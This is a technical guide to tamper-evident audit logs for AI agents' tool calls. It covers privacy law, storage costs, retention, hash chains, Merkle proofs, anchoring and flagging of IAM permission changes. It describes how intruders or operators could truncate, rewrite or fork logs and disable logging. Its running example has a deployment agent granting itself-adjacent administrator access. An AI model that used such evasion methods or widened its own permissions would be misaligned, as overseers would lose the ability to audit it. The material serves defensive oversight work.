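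Whether the same data counts as personal can depend on which organisation holds it. A storage company that keeps the payloads for the operator must treat them as personal data even without the key, because the EDPB assesses such a company from its customer's position. It assesses an independent recipient by that recipient's own means of identifying people. A company that receives only a single hash computed over thousands of records would probably hold no personal data.

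The EDPB also counts rogue employees and criminals among those who might identify someone, and warns against assuming that nobody has a motive. It gives easily reversed pseudonyms as a simple example of data that isn't anonymous. It doesn't discuss audit logs, but a plain hash of a nine-digit customer number seems to be such a pseudonym.

The EDPB has considered hashes more directly in its guidelines on blockchains, which are hash chains that many parties keep copies of. A single operator's log raises much the same legal problem as a public blockchain, because no one can remove an entry from either unnoticed. The EDPB partly excludes chains controlled by and for one organisation from these guidelines, but it suggests that the protective measures could help with any blockchain that processes personal data.

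The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), also dates from 7 July. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board considers hashes without a salt or key generally insufficient for confidentiality on a public blockchain. Even a salted or keyed hash remains personal data. The board prefers to keep personal data off the chain, whether readable, encrypted or hashed.

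The EDPB (2025) took a less strict view in a summary of the 2025 draft. It recommended putting a hash or commitment on the chain and keeping the data elsewhere, and wrote that once the data is deleted, the hash or commitment alone can't identify anyone. This is true of a digest whose secret salt the operator has destroyed, but not of a plain hash of a customer number, because a thief can still recover the number from the hash in a second after the operator deletes the original.

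The final guidelines are more precise about commitments, which are values that fix a piece of data without revealing it. PPC Land reports that a commitment can no longer be used to identify anyone if the scheme perfectly hides the data and the operator deletes both the data and the "witness", the secret needed to open the commitment. Perfect hiding means that even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the data. A salted SHA-256 digest doesn't meet that standard in theory, although nobody could exploit the difference with any foreseeable computer. It's unclear whether a regulator would accept a salted digest, but it seems a reasonable choice for an ordinary operator.

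According to PPC Land's summary, the board is similarly cautious about crypto-erasure because destroying the key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption. An operator should therefore also delete the encrypted payload wherever it can, and rely on key destruction for backups and write-once copies. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether key destruction satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

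After the operator erases a payload, the metadata in the audit record still contains "engineer-042", and the operator can look up who that is. In the running example, the readable record also contains the wording of the engineer's request. "Repair failing release 5521" is harmless, but a support agent's record might contain "Refund Anna Meyer's last order", so free text written by users should go in the encrypted payload by default. The table that links pseudonyms to names should also be stored separately, so that the operator can delete a person's row when there is no longer a reason to keep it.

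The EDPB's work programme for 2026 and 2027 includes guidelines on pseudonymisation, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, although earlier programmes also listed them.

### What storage costs

Suppose a company's agents make 2 million calls a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes for each event with all their protections on, which comes to about 1 gigabyte a day. If each call also has a 20-kilobyte payload, the payloads add 40 gigabytes a day, or 7.3 terabytes over 183 days.

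The table below assumes that a searchable log service charges 50 cents for each gigabyte it takes in and 3 cents a month to keep it. It also assumes that ordinary file storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month and that archive storage, where retrieving a file can take hours, costs 0.1 cents. These are close to Amazon's list prices in the United States in recent years, but prices differ between providers and regions, so an operator should use its own. The monthly costs apply once the store holds 183 days of data.

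| | Records, 512 bytes per call | Payloads, 20 KB per call |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per day | 1.02 GB | 40 GB |
| Volume over 183 days | 187 GB | 7,320 GB |
| Searchable log service, per month | $21 | $830 |
| Ordinary file storage, per month | $4 | $168 |
| Archive storage, per month | $0.19 | $7 |

The figures in the records column are too low for the running example, whose two JSON entries total roughly 2 kilobytes with full-length hashes. An operator who uses those entries should multiply the column by four.

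Even $830 a month is a small expense for a company whose agents make 60 million calls in that time, but most of it is wasted on sending encrypted payloads to a search service that can't search them. The operator can instead put only the records into the search service, keep the payloads in ordinary file storage for 30 days and then move them to the archive. At any time, 1,200 gigabytes of payloads would be in file storage and 6,120 in the archive. This would cost about $55 a month in total, including $21 for the records.

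Fees for writing files can exceed the cost of storing them. If the archive charges 5 cents per 1,000 files, which is again close to Amazon's price, storing 2 million payloads a day as separate files costs $100 a day. That is over $3,000 a month for data that costs $7 to keep. Packing 1,000 payloads into each file reduces the fee to about $3 a month. The operator then can't delete a single payload without rewriting the whole file, but with crypto-erasure it can destroy that payload's key instead, which avoids the rewrite and keeps the lower fee.

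### Ways to store less

Many payloads repeat, since several agents may read the same manual or long build log within an hour. The operator can store one copy for all of them, as it does with configurations. The recorder has to look for duplicates before encryption, because identical payloads look different when encrypted under different keys. It should use a keyed hash to recognise them, since a thief could use an index of plain hashes to test guesses about what the payloads contain. Deduplication works well for public documents but poorly for personal data, because several records would share one copy and one key, and erasing the payload for one record would erase it for all. Compression also has to come before encryption but has no comparable drawback, so the operator should try it first.

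Tiering, the move from file storage to the archive, loses no information but slows an investigation. Most questions about an agent probably come up within days, while the payloads are still in fast storage. For an incident that surfaces after three months, waiting half a day for the archive is usually acceptable. The operator should always keep the key table in fast storage, because an archived key takes as long to destroy as to retrieve.

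Truncating long payloads saves space, but it suits results better than parameters. The first and last few kilobytes of a 50-megabyte build log may be all that anyone reads, and a digest of the full text lets the operator verify a complete copy if one is found elsewhere. Truncating parameters is dangerous because an attacker who knows the limit can put harmless text first and the harmful part after it. Truncation is also unnecessary for IAM calls. AWS limits a managed policy to 6,144 characters, not counting white space, so even a long policy fits easily within an average-sized payload.

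Sampling keeps a random selection of payloads and discards the others. It works for measuring how often tools fail, but not for investigating a specific incident, because an operator that keeps one payload in 100 has a 1% chance of having the one it needs. An attack usually consists of several calls, and the chance of having all their payloads is close to zero.

An operator that keeps only a sample of payloads should still keep every audit record, because a missing record would look the same as a deletion. It should keep all payloads for a period, such as 30 days, before sampling, so that investigators can first save everything from a suspicious session. It should select the payloads to keep using a keyed hash of each call's identifier, with a key that the agent can't read. The agent then can't predict which calls' payloads will be kept, and an auditor who receives the key can check that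 the operator didn't choose them by hand.

Some payloads should never be part of the sample. The operator should keep the payload of every call that:

- creates or changes identities, credentials or permissions;
- deletes data, or changes what the recorder saves;
- sends money, messages or files to someone outside the company;
- needed a person's approval;
- ended in a refusal, a failure or an unknown outcome;
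- used a new tool or a changed configuration for the first time.

Storing these exceptions costs little. If one call in 1,000 changes permissions, there are 2,000 payloads a day to keep, or 40 megabytes. Six months of these payloads take up 7.3 gigabytes, which costs 17 cents a month even in ordinary file storage.

### How long to keep the log

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 covers the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26(6) covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These requirements apply unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep these logs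 as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to the same dates as the logging requirement in Article 12. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), but that paragraph requires only that the system be able to record events.

Six months can be longer than 183 days. For example, 1 March to 1 September is 184 days, so a rule that automatically deletes records after 183 days would delete them a day too early. Operators subject to the law should count in calendar months or add a small margin.

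The six-month minimum doesn't require keeping full payloads, since Article 12 doesn't specify that the log must contain them. An operator can keep records longer than payloads, and the payloads of permission changes longer than those of customer queries. Separate retention periods also make erasure requests easier to handle. A legal duty to keep logs may justify refusing to delete a record within the six months, but it is a weaker reason to keep a copy of someone's medical letter that the agent happened to open.

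Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, to leave time for audits and investigations. That seems sensible for most calls, and the archive keeps the extra months cheap. A year of payloads in the example would take up 14.6 terabytes and cost about $15 a month at the archive price.

A fixed retention period is less suitable for permission changes, because their effects can outlast it. If someone misuses the release role in November 2027, a 12-month rule will have deleted the October 2026 entry that records how the role got its permissions. The retention period for such an entry should begin when someone removes the permission, not when the agent grants it.

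## Making later changes to the log detectable

If the operator keeps an entry until someone removes the permission, it may stay in the log for years, and anyone who can write to the log store could change it in that time. The operator can make such changes detectable by adding several layers of protection. The inner layers help reveal changes by outsiders and careless insiders, and the outermost, a fingerprint of the log that someone else holds, helps reveal changes by the operator.

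### Chaining four entries

In a hash chain, each entry's value depends on the entry itself, r_i, and on the value before it:

- h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

This Python program chains the last four calls of the running example, changes the second and chains them again:

```python
import hashlib

def chain(entries):
    value, values = bytes(32), []
    for entry in entries:
        value = hashlib.sha256(value + entry.encode("utf-8")).digest()
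        values.append(value)
    return values

entries = [
    "117 read build log",
    "118 attach AdministratorAccess to release-runner",
    "119 restart release 5521",
    "120 check release status",
]
before = chain(entries)
entries[1] = "118 attach ReadOnlyAccess to release-runner"
after = chain(entries)
print([old == new for old, new in zip(before, after)])
```

The program prints `[True, False, False, False]`. The value for call 117 stays the same because the change comes after it. The value for call 118 differs because its entry changed, and the last two differ because each value depends on the one before it.

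An investigator usually has only the log file, not a list of the earlier values. In the running example, each entry contains the hash of the whole entry before it. After the edit to entry 118, entry 119 still contains the old hash, so the mismatch shows where the change is. An intruder can put the new hash into entry 119, but that changes entry 119 and breaks the link in entry 120, so the intruder has to keep repairing links to the end of the log.

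An intruder can edit the newest entry without breaking a link, because no later entry contains its hash. The intruder can also delete any number of entries from the end, since the links between the remaining entries stay intact. This gap is serious because an intruder who has just misused an agent will mostly want to remove the last few minutes of the log.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file has an even easier task. In the program above, the list `after` is a valid chain for a false history, and creating it took one more call to the same function. The company in the storage example, with 2 million calls a day, collects 366 million entries in 183 days. At a million entries a second, a modest speed for SHA-256, recomputing the whole chain takes about six minutes. Kodathala acknowledges that a checker can detect a complete rewrite of his gateway's database only if someone has stored the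 latest hash elsewhere.

A chain alone protects against disk errors and against people who can change only some entries. Its main benefit is that one short value depends on the entire history, so the other layers only have to protect that value.

### Signing with keys that expire

The recorder can sign the latest chain value, say once a minute, and each signature covers every entry up to that point. An intruder who reaches the log store but not the recorder can recompute the chain but can't sign the result. If the intruder takes over the recorder too, they can use its private key to sign a new history from the beginning. A hardware security module would stop them from copying the key, but they could still use it to sign false values while they controlled the recorder.

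To prevent someone who steals the current key from forging earlier entries, the logger can replace the key often and destroy the old one, as Schneier and Kelsey do after every entry. This protection is called forward security, and *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) studies it in general.

Schneier and Kelsey's design also detects when someone has cut a log short. When the recorder closes a log file, it writes a closing entry and destroys the current key. Suppose an intruder arrives after call 120 and wants the log to end at call 117. They would need a closing entry in position 118, protected with the key for that position, which no longer exists. The trusted machine would therefore receive a log without a proper ending. Someone would then need to investigate whether an intruder had cut the log or the recorder had crashed.

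An intruder might instead delete the whole file and claim that logging never started. To make this detectable, the recorder sends the first key to the trusted machine when logging starts and waits for a reply. If none arrives in time, the recorder records the failed start in the log and closes it. The trusted machine should then receive either a full log or this short one, so a missing file is suspicious whether or not the reply arrived.

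These keys are shared secrets, so an outsider can't check the log without also being able to forge it. To let outsiders check the log safely, the recorder could create a new pair of signing keys every hour, sign the new public key with the old private key and then destroy the old private key. Anyone could follow the sequence of public keys from the first to the latest. An intruder who broke into the recorder at 14:50 could rewrite what it had signed since 14:00, but nothing earlier.

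Neither version protects against the operator, because outsiders cannot confirm that the operator destroyed a key. An operator that secretly kept every key could rebuild any part of the log with valid signatures.

### Proving one entry without the whole log

To confirm that a single call, such as entry 118, belongs to the chain, an auditor who holds the latest chain value has to recompute every later link, so the operator must supply data for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that such a proof might take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million, while their own design needs 3 kilobytes.

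The saving comes from a Merkle tree, in which the recorder hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, until one remains. For the four calls:

- a = H(r_117), b = H(r_118), c = H(r_119), d = H(r_120)
- left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)
- root = H(left, right)

To show that the log contains call 118, the operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, a and right. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, computes H(H(a, b), right) and compares the result with the root. The auditor doesn't need the other three entries, which might concern other customers.

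Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For the 366 million entries from half a year of calls, it would have at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The recorder should put different labels in front of entries and pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that no one can present a pair as an entry. When the number of entries is odd, Bindschaedler and colleagues repeat the last one, so a tree with calls 117, 118 and 119 has the same root as a tree with calls 117, 118, 119 and 119. The sequence numbers in their entries would expose the repeat, but storing the number of entries with the root is safer. This count and the root form a checkpoint, a commitment to the whole log at one moment.

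### Proving that the log only grew

If the recorder produces a checkpoint every minute, each could commit to a different version of the earlier entries. An inclusion proof wouldn't reveal this, because it connects an entry with only one checkpoint. The operator therefore also needs consistency proofs, which show that a later checkpoint contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order.

Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The auditor has the two roots and receives five hashes:

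- one that covers entries 1 and 2 together;
- one for entry 3;
- one for entry 4;
- one that covers entries 5 and 6 together;
- one for entry 7.

The auditor uses the first two hashes to recompute the old root and all five to recompute the new one. If both results match, the first three entries can't have changed between the checkpoints, although the auditor hasn't read any of them.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same kind of tree. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has received a signed timestamp for a certificate can later request an inclusion proof from the log. Failure to provide one is evidence that the log isn't working correctly. An agent's gateway could send customers similar signed receipts. A customer with the receipt for the call that attached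 the administrator policy could prove that the entry once existed, even if the operator later deleted it.

The tree can also support searches. Crosby and Wallach add a summary to each branch, such as the number of IAM calls below it, and include the summary in the hash. An operator asked for all the IAM calls in October can then prove that it left none out, because every branch it skipped has a count of zero. The proof depends on the recorder's labels, so an IAM call labelled as routine would still be missing. Crosby and Wallach use the same method to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. An operator could then delete routine records after a year and keep those for permission changes.

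Speed is unlikely to be a problem. A 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, including signing each one. A company with 2 million calls a day needs to log an average of 23 a second.

However, the operator can build a new tree over a false history as easily as a new chain. Crosby and Wallach point out that the operator can tamper with any entry it knows nobody will check. They therefore require clients to send each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest.

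### Two valid histories

Suppose the operator keeps two logs that are identical through call 117. Call 118 attaches the administrator policy in the auditor's log and the read-only policy in the customer's log. Each log has an intact chain, a correct tree and valid signatures. The consistency proofs also work, because the operator only appends to each log.

Neither reader can discover the deception from their own log alone, because nothing is wrong with it. But if the auditor and the customer exchange checkpoints, they will find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator. No honest operator would sign both, so the two signatures are proof of misconduct.

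But the auditor and the customer may not know about each other, and a court that gets involved two years later couldn't have exchanged checkpoints at the time. Anchoring solves this by depositing each checkpoint with a party or in a medium where the operator can't alter it. Every reader then compares their log with the same deposited value, so if the operator has shown two readers different histories, at least one won't match.

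Anchoring also shows that an entry existed by a certain time. If the operator deposited a checkpoint covering call 118 at 14:33 on 5 October, the entry for that call must have existed by then, with its approval fields empty. The operator can't add an approver the following week without changing the root. It could have changed the entry in the minute before the deposit, so shorter intervals between checkpoints leave less time for undetected changes.

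The deposited checkpoint can't restore a lost log. If the operator deletes the whole log, the checkpoint proves only that a log of a certain size once existed.

### Where to deposit checkpoints

The main options differ in whom a reader has to trust and in whether they expose two histories.

| Option | Who must be honest | Who can check | Does it expose two histories? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
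| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | Anyone with read access | Not if the operator keeps a second store | Ordinary storage |
| Signed digest files | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the files and the public key | Only if readers compare their files | Almost nothing |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Anyone with the timestamp and the authority's certificate | No, it will timestamp both | Low |
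| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Anyone with the proof and the witnesses' public keys | Yes | Low |
| Public blockchain | Enough of the network that maintains it | Anyone with the proof | Yes, if readers know the operator's address on it | About 0.2 cents to $7 per checkpoint, on assumed fees |

**Write-once storage** prevents a file from being changed or deleted until a set date. It is the only option in the table that preserves the entries, and it works well against an intruder or an agent clearing disk space. Many products enforce this in software on ordinary disks, so someone with physical access and full privileges might get around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, which seems right.

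**A timestamping authority** receives a hash, adds the time and signs both. It never receives the log, so the operator reveals almost nothing. But the authority doesn't check whether a hash is consistent with earlier ones from the same operator, who could have two versions of its log timestamped every hour and later produce whichever set it preferred. Sending each timestamp to the customer immediately prevents this, but then the customer's copy of the checkpoint provides most of the protection.

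**A transparency log** publishes a growing list of entries or checkpoints with a Merkle tree over them. Its operator could show different lists to different people, so these logs use witnesses. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those the witness signed before. A witness needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log and never receives the entries. With one checkpoint a minute and proofs of about a kilobyte, an agent's log would send each witness less than 2 megabytes a day.

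The number of signatures a reader requires determines how many dishonest witnesses the operator needs to support two histories. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept any checkpoint with three signatures. One dishonest witness is enough, because it can sign both versions while two honest witnesses sign one and the other two sign the other. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but readers can't accept any new checkpoint while two witnesses are unavailable.

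Standards for this approach are recent. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF issued on its standards track in March 2026, defines a general architecture for publishing signed statements. A draft by Mih (2026) describes a design closer to an agent's audit log, in which the operator keeps the log locally and sends signed checkpoints to a witness, which checks their consistency and stores or countersigns them.

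Finding suitable witnesses may be harder than meeting the standard. A team at Google runs some for development, but transparency.dev warns that nobody should rely on them, since the team may withdraw or reset them without notice. According to Help Net Security, Kuan's planned witness service for halo-record would store the number of records and the latest hash. Because halo-record uses a chain, it has no short consistency proof, so a witness that stores only those two values can't check whether today's log extends yesterday's. An auditor with the full log could still check this later.

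### How CloudTrail chains its digest files

AWS's request log, CloudTrail, has used signed digest files for years. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, a customer who turns on integrity validation receives a digest file every hour. Each digest file lists the log files delivered in that hour, with a SHA-256 hash of each, and includes the hash and signature of the previous digest file.

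To sign a digest file, according to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, CloudTrail combines four items:

- the time at which the digest's hour ends;
- the place where the digest file is stored;
- the digest file's hash;
- the signature of the previous digest file.

AWS then hashes the result and signs it with a private key it keeps for each region. Customers can download the matching public key. The signature of the newest digest is in the stored file's metadata, so anyone who archives the files elsewhere has to copy the metadata too.

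If an administrator deletes the log file containing the request that attached the administrator policy, validation fails because the digest for that hour still lists the file. If the administrator also deletes the digest, the next digest still refers to it. The administrator can't rewrite both files undetected without AWS's private key. CloudTrail delivers a digest even for hours without activity, so a reader can tell a quiet hour from a missing digest.

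An administrator can still turn the protection off. If someone disables validation at noon on 2 January and re-enables it at noon on 10 January, the log files from those eight days have no digests. The new series begins with a digest whose fields for the previous digest file are empty, like the first digest a new customer receives. A reader should therefore ask for an explanation of every starting digest. AWS also notes that its validation command checks only the log files that digests refer to, so a forged extra file in the same folder wouldn't cause an error.

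Bindschaedler and colleagues object that this design requires trust in AWS, which fails if AWS is a party to the dispute. In the running example, the dispute is between the agent's operator and its customer, and neither has AWS's signing key. CloudTrail's digests are therefore already a reasonable form of third-party anchoring for the cloud service's record of the role change.

The operator could also use CloudTrail's signed digests for the gateway's log. Once an hour, the gateway could open a session whose name contains the log's latest root and number of entries, just as a session name can contain a caller context hash. CloudTrail would record the request in a log file, and AWS would sign a digest covering that file within about an hour. This costs almost nothing, but the customer must know in advance which AWS account to check, since the operator could keep a different history in a second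 account.

### Whether only a blockchain avoids prior agreement

No single organisation can rewrite a public blockchain, because many parties keep copies of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use one to anchor their log. At the end of each epoch, usually 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree with root M_t and links it to the epoch before:

- R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))

It then sends R_t and a hash of the previous value to a contract, a small program on the blockchain. The contract stores both with the epoch's number, the sender's address and the time. If the operator later removes a whole epoch from its log, the hash stored with the next epoch no longer matches the value before it. The events themselves stay off the blockchain.

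The paper argues that this is the only kind of anchoring that needs no prior agreement between the parties. Signed digests, timestamps and transparency logs all require both sides to have agreed beforehand whose key or service they will trust. Not needing that agreement would be an advantage for two companies whose agents first interacted an hour before something went wrong.

The paper's own conditions weaken the claim. A reader has to know which contract and which sender's address belong to the operator, and the operator publishes these separately, for example in a signed document. An operator that publishes them only after a dispute has begun could already have anchored two different histories from two addresses, and could then publish the address that suits it. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rule for conflicting anchors, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct,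 but the rule applies only to anchors from the same address. The customer therefore needs a reliable copy of the address from before the dispute. The parties also still need a separate arrangement for access to the payloads.

The contrast with other services also seems overstated. An operator can send its checkpoints to a timestamping authority or a public transparency log without asking the customer. The customer has to decide later whether to trust that service, just as they would with a blockchain. On the cheaper networks that the paper recommends, a single company often decides which transactions to include and in what order. It could delay an anchor, although the operator can usually bypass the company by submitting the transaction to the main network.

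Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test signed digests or timestamps, so their experiments can't settle the question. They report that only their full system let a neutral party verify the log. That is true of the five versions they tested, but the other four had no anchoring.

A blockchain has an advantage over a timestamping authority because it keeps all the anchors from one address in a single public sequence. A customer who distrusts every company that might run a witness may also more readily accept a large public network. For most disputes, though, a transparency log with independent witnesses offers the same protection without transaction fees.

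Two companies whose agents work together can detect changes to each other's logs without a third party. Schneier and Kelsey describe how machines can link their logs by sending each other their current chain values and recording what they receive. If each company signs its value and sends it with every delegated task, neither can later rewrite its log without contradicting a signature that the other already holds. They need only each other's public keys, which they probably need anyway to authenticate the agents. A vendor with a few large customers could achieve much the same thing by emailing them its latest checkpoint every day.

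### What each layer caught in tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds to detection. They generated a synthetic log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. The table shows the share of positions at which their checker detected the change.

| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
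| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Plain logs without a chain revealed none of these attacks, and no version raised a false alarm.

The 90% detection rate depends on which ten entries the team tested. The chain missed only the edit to the last entry, because no entry follows it. If the team had tampered with every entry in turn, the chain would have caught 99.99% of the edits. But an attacker doesn't choose entries at random, and the newest is a likely target.

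The Merkle trees closed this gap because the recorder had already stored the last entry's hash in a finished tree. There were 10,000 events and a tree for every 100, so the last event completed the last tree. In a running log, up to 99 of the newest events don't yet belong to a finished tree, so this result is better than an operator should expect.

The simulated attacker was also fairly weak. It evidently didn't recompute the chain after each edit, because otherwise the chain would have detected nothing. An operator or an intruder with full access would recompute the chain and rebuild the trees, and the first two columns of the table would then contain only zeros, unless someone had kept an earlier root elsewhere.

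To test the second history, the team anchored one version of the log, created another with a separate recorder, and compared the second with the anchors of the first. The roots differed at all ten positions, which follows almost directly from the design. The test confirms that the software works, but it was already clear without an experiment that examining a single consistent log can't reveal whether another exists.

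### What the protection costs

Together, these layers add little delay. In 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events on a laptop, the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event. That was about 27 microseconds more than plain JSON logging, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 as added delay. Most of the time went into the hash chain. The chain and the trees added 36 bytes to a structured event.

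Every hundredth event takes longer than the median because it completes a tree, and the recorder must then also prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. The slowest 1% of events therefore took about 30 milliseconds or more, not counting the time to send the transaction. A production recorder could do this work in the background. Even if it didn't, the delay would be small compared with the cloud service's response time in the running example.

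The team also replayed five real SWE-agent sessions, where the full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4 microseconds. The sessions contain 38 events, with no approvals or delegation between agents. The delay seems similarly small for real events, but 38 events are too few to show how often long pauses occur.

To estimate the blockchain fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 transactions to a test network and measured the computing work each required. They converted this into dollars using assumed fees and a price of $2,500 for one unit of Ethereum's currency. The table shows their estimates for 100,000 events at one per second. A rollup is a cheaper network that processes transactions itself and publishes the results on Ethereum.

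| Events per anchor | Longest time without an anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The rollup figures may be too low because they don't seem to include the separate fee that many rollups charge for publishing data on Ethereum. Fees and currency prices also change quickly. The large difference between the two columns is more reliable than any single amount, since the team assumed a fee 3,000 times higher on Ethereum.

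### How often to anchor

A shorter interval gives an intruder or a dishonest operator less time to change an entry before its checkpoint is stored where they can't alter it. Schneier and Kelsey describe the same trade-off for a machine that sends its log to a trusted one, and suggest that the machine connect about as often as its owner expects a break-in. That rule is hard to apply to an operator, which can decide to falsify an entry at any moment. A better guide is how quickly someone could notice an embarrassing entry and change it.

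Anchoring after a fixed number of events, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, doesn't suit most agents. The company with 2 million calls a day would send an anchor every four seconds and pay about $1,400 a month on a rollup, compared with the $55 it pays to store its records and payloads. An agent that makes ten calls a day would not have its first anchor for ten days, which leaves plenty of time for someone to rewrite its records.

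Anchoring by the clock works better for both:

| Interval | Rollup, per month | Ethereum, per month |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | $99 | $297,000 |
| One hour | $1.65 | $4,960 |
| One day | $0.07 | $207 |

These amounts use the same assumed fees and don't depend on the number of calls, because one root can cover any number of entries. An operator could also combine options, for example by sending a checkpoint to witnesses every minute and anchoring one on Ethereum every day.

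Sending checkpoints to a public blockchain at a fixed interval of one minute reveals nothing about individual calls and leaves very little time to rewrite an entry. An extra checkpoint immediately after each IAM call would shorten that time for the entries that matter most, but it would also let anyone see when the company's permissions change, which an attacker might find useful.

A fixed schedule also makes delays visible. An operator that wants time to alter an entry could hold back the next checkpoint and blame the network. If customers know a checkpoint is due every minute, anyone watching will notice a half-hour gap after call 118. The easiest way to keep watch is for the customer's own systems to fetch each checkpoint and raise an alarm when one is late.

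## Choosing which IAM calls to flag

Customers can detect a late checkpoint without reading any log entries, but nobody can tell from a checkpoint that call 118 was a mistake. People can read only a tiny fraction of 2 million calls a day, so the operator needs rules for choosing which ones they read. IAM calls should have their own rules because a single call can expand what an agent is allowed to do next. If the deployment agent restarts the wrong release, only that release is affected, whereas the administrator policy gives access to the whole account. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and warns that the effects of a wrong permission grow quickly because agents act so fast.

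The rules below are for AWS, where CloudTrail logs the requests. Microsoft splits the same information between the Azure Activity Log, which covers access to cloud resources, and the Microsoft Entra audit log, which covers users, applications and their credentials. Google records it in the Admin Activity log, part of Cloud Audit Logs. The rules need some changes to work on these systems. For example, Google Cloud's SetIamPolicy call can either add or remove permissions, so a rule that matches only the call's name is nearly useless.

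### Sorting calls by their effect

| Effect | Typical AWS calls | Why it matters | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing identities | ListUsers, ListRoles | Changes nothing, though an unusual number of these calls may deserve a look | Record |
| Creating credentials | CreateAccessKey, CreateLoginProfile | The credential can outlast the agent's session | Hold for approval |
| Granting permissions | AttachRolePolicy, PutUserPolicy | Everyone who uses the identity can do more | Hold, except for narrow grants on an agreed list |
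| Changing who may use a role | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | Existing permissions become available to someone new | Hold for approval |
| Taking on a role | AssumeRole | Normal at the start of a session | Flag if the role isn't on the agent's list |
| Switching off logging | StopLogging, DeleteTrail | New log files and digests stop arriving | Hold for approval |

The verb in a call's name is a poor guide to its class. DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary removes a limit on what a role may do, although its name suggests a reduction. SetDefaultPolicyVersion can restore an old, wider version of a policy without anyone writing a new one.

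The table also leaves out most of the ways an identity can gain permissions. Hu and Khurshid (2023) searched more than 14,000 AWS operations for these ways in *TAC* and condensed the results into 219 templates. Each template consists of a type of identity that passes on permissions, a type that gains them, and the operations that connect the two.

| How an identity gains permissions | Example | Templates |
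|---|---|---|
| By a direct request to IAM | AttachUserPolicy | 15 |
| Through another service that changes its permissions | UpdateStack | 149 |
| By joining an identity that has them | AddUserToGroup | 6 |
| By running code as another identity | UpdateFunctionCode | 42 |
| With new or reset credentials | CreateAccessKey | 7 |

Of the 219 templates, 191 involve changes made through another service or code that runs as another identity. A watch list of well-known IAM calls would miss most of them. The counts don't measure how often each path occurs in real accounts, so the list is still a sensible place to start.

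TAC examines an account's configuration rather than its log. It builds a graph of users, roles and services, then passes permissions along the connections until no more permissions spread. If an identity can use its permissions to open a new connection that leads to the target permission, TAC reports a path. An operator could run this before deploying an agent to check whether the agent's role could ever gain administrator rights. A log rule is still necessary, because the deployment agent had permission to change roles and used it as IAM allowed.

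### Roles handed to a service

Passing a role to a service is a common kind of grant, but it has no event of its own. When someone creates a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs code on demand, they choose the role the function will use, and AWS checks whether they have the `iam:PassRole` permission for that role. AWS treats PassRole as an action in policies, with a condition that can limit which resource receives the role, but a program can't send it as a request.

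A rule that matches only CloudTrail events named PassRole will never fire. It has to read the role from the parameters of the call that used the permission, such as a call to create a function or a virtual machine. For a Lambda function, that event is named CreateFunction20150331. If CloudFormation, which builds resources from a template, creates the function, the role may appear only in a later event with CloudFormation as the caller.

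Classmethod's *AWS MCP Server has been announced for use in Preview at #AWSreInvent* reported that, during the preview of AWS's MCP server, the event name in the log differed from the one in the documentation. Designers should therefore test every rule on a real event.

### What a CloudTrail event contains

The event for call 118 might look like this, with invented values and some fields left out:

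```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-10-05T14:32:07Z",
  "eventSource": "iam.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "AttachRolePolicy",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/deploy-agent/release-5521-118.2U5...yc",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sourceIdentity": "engineer-042.k7Q...0w"
    }
  },
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleName": "release-runner",
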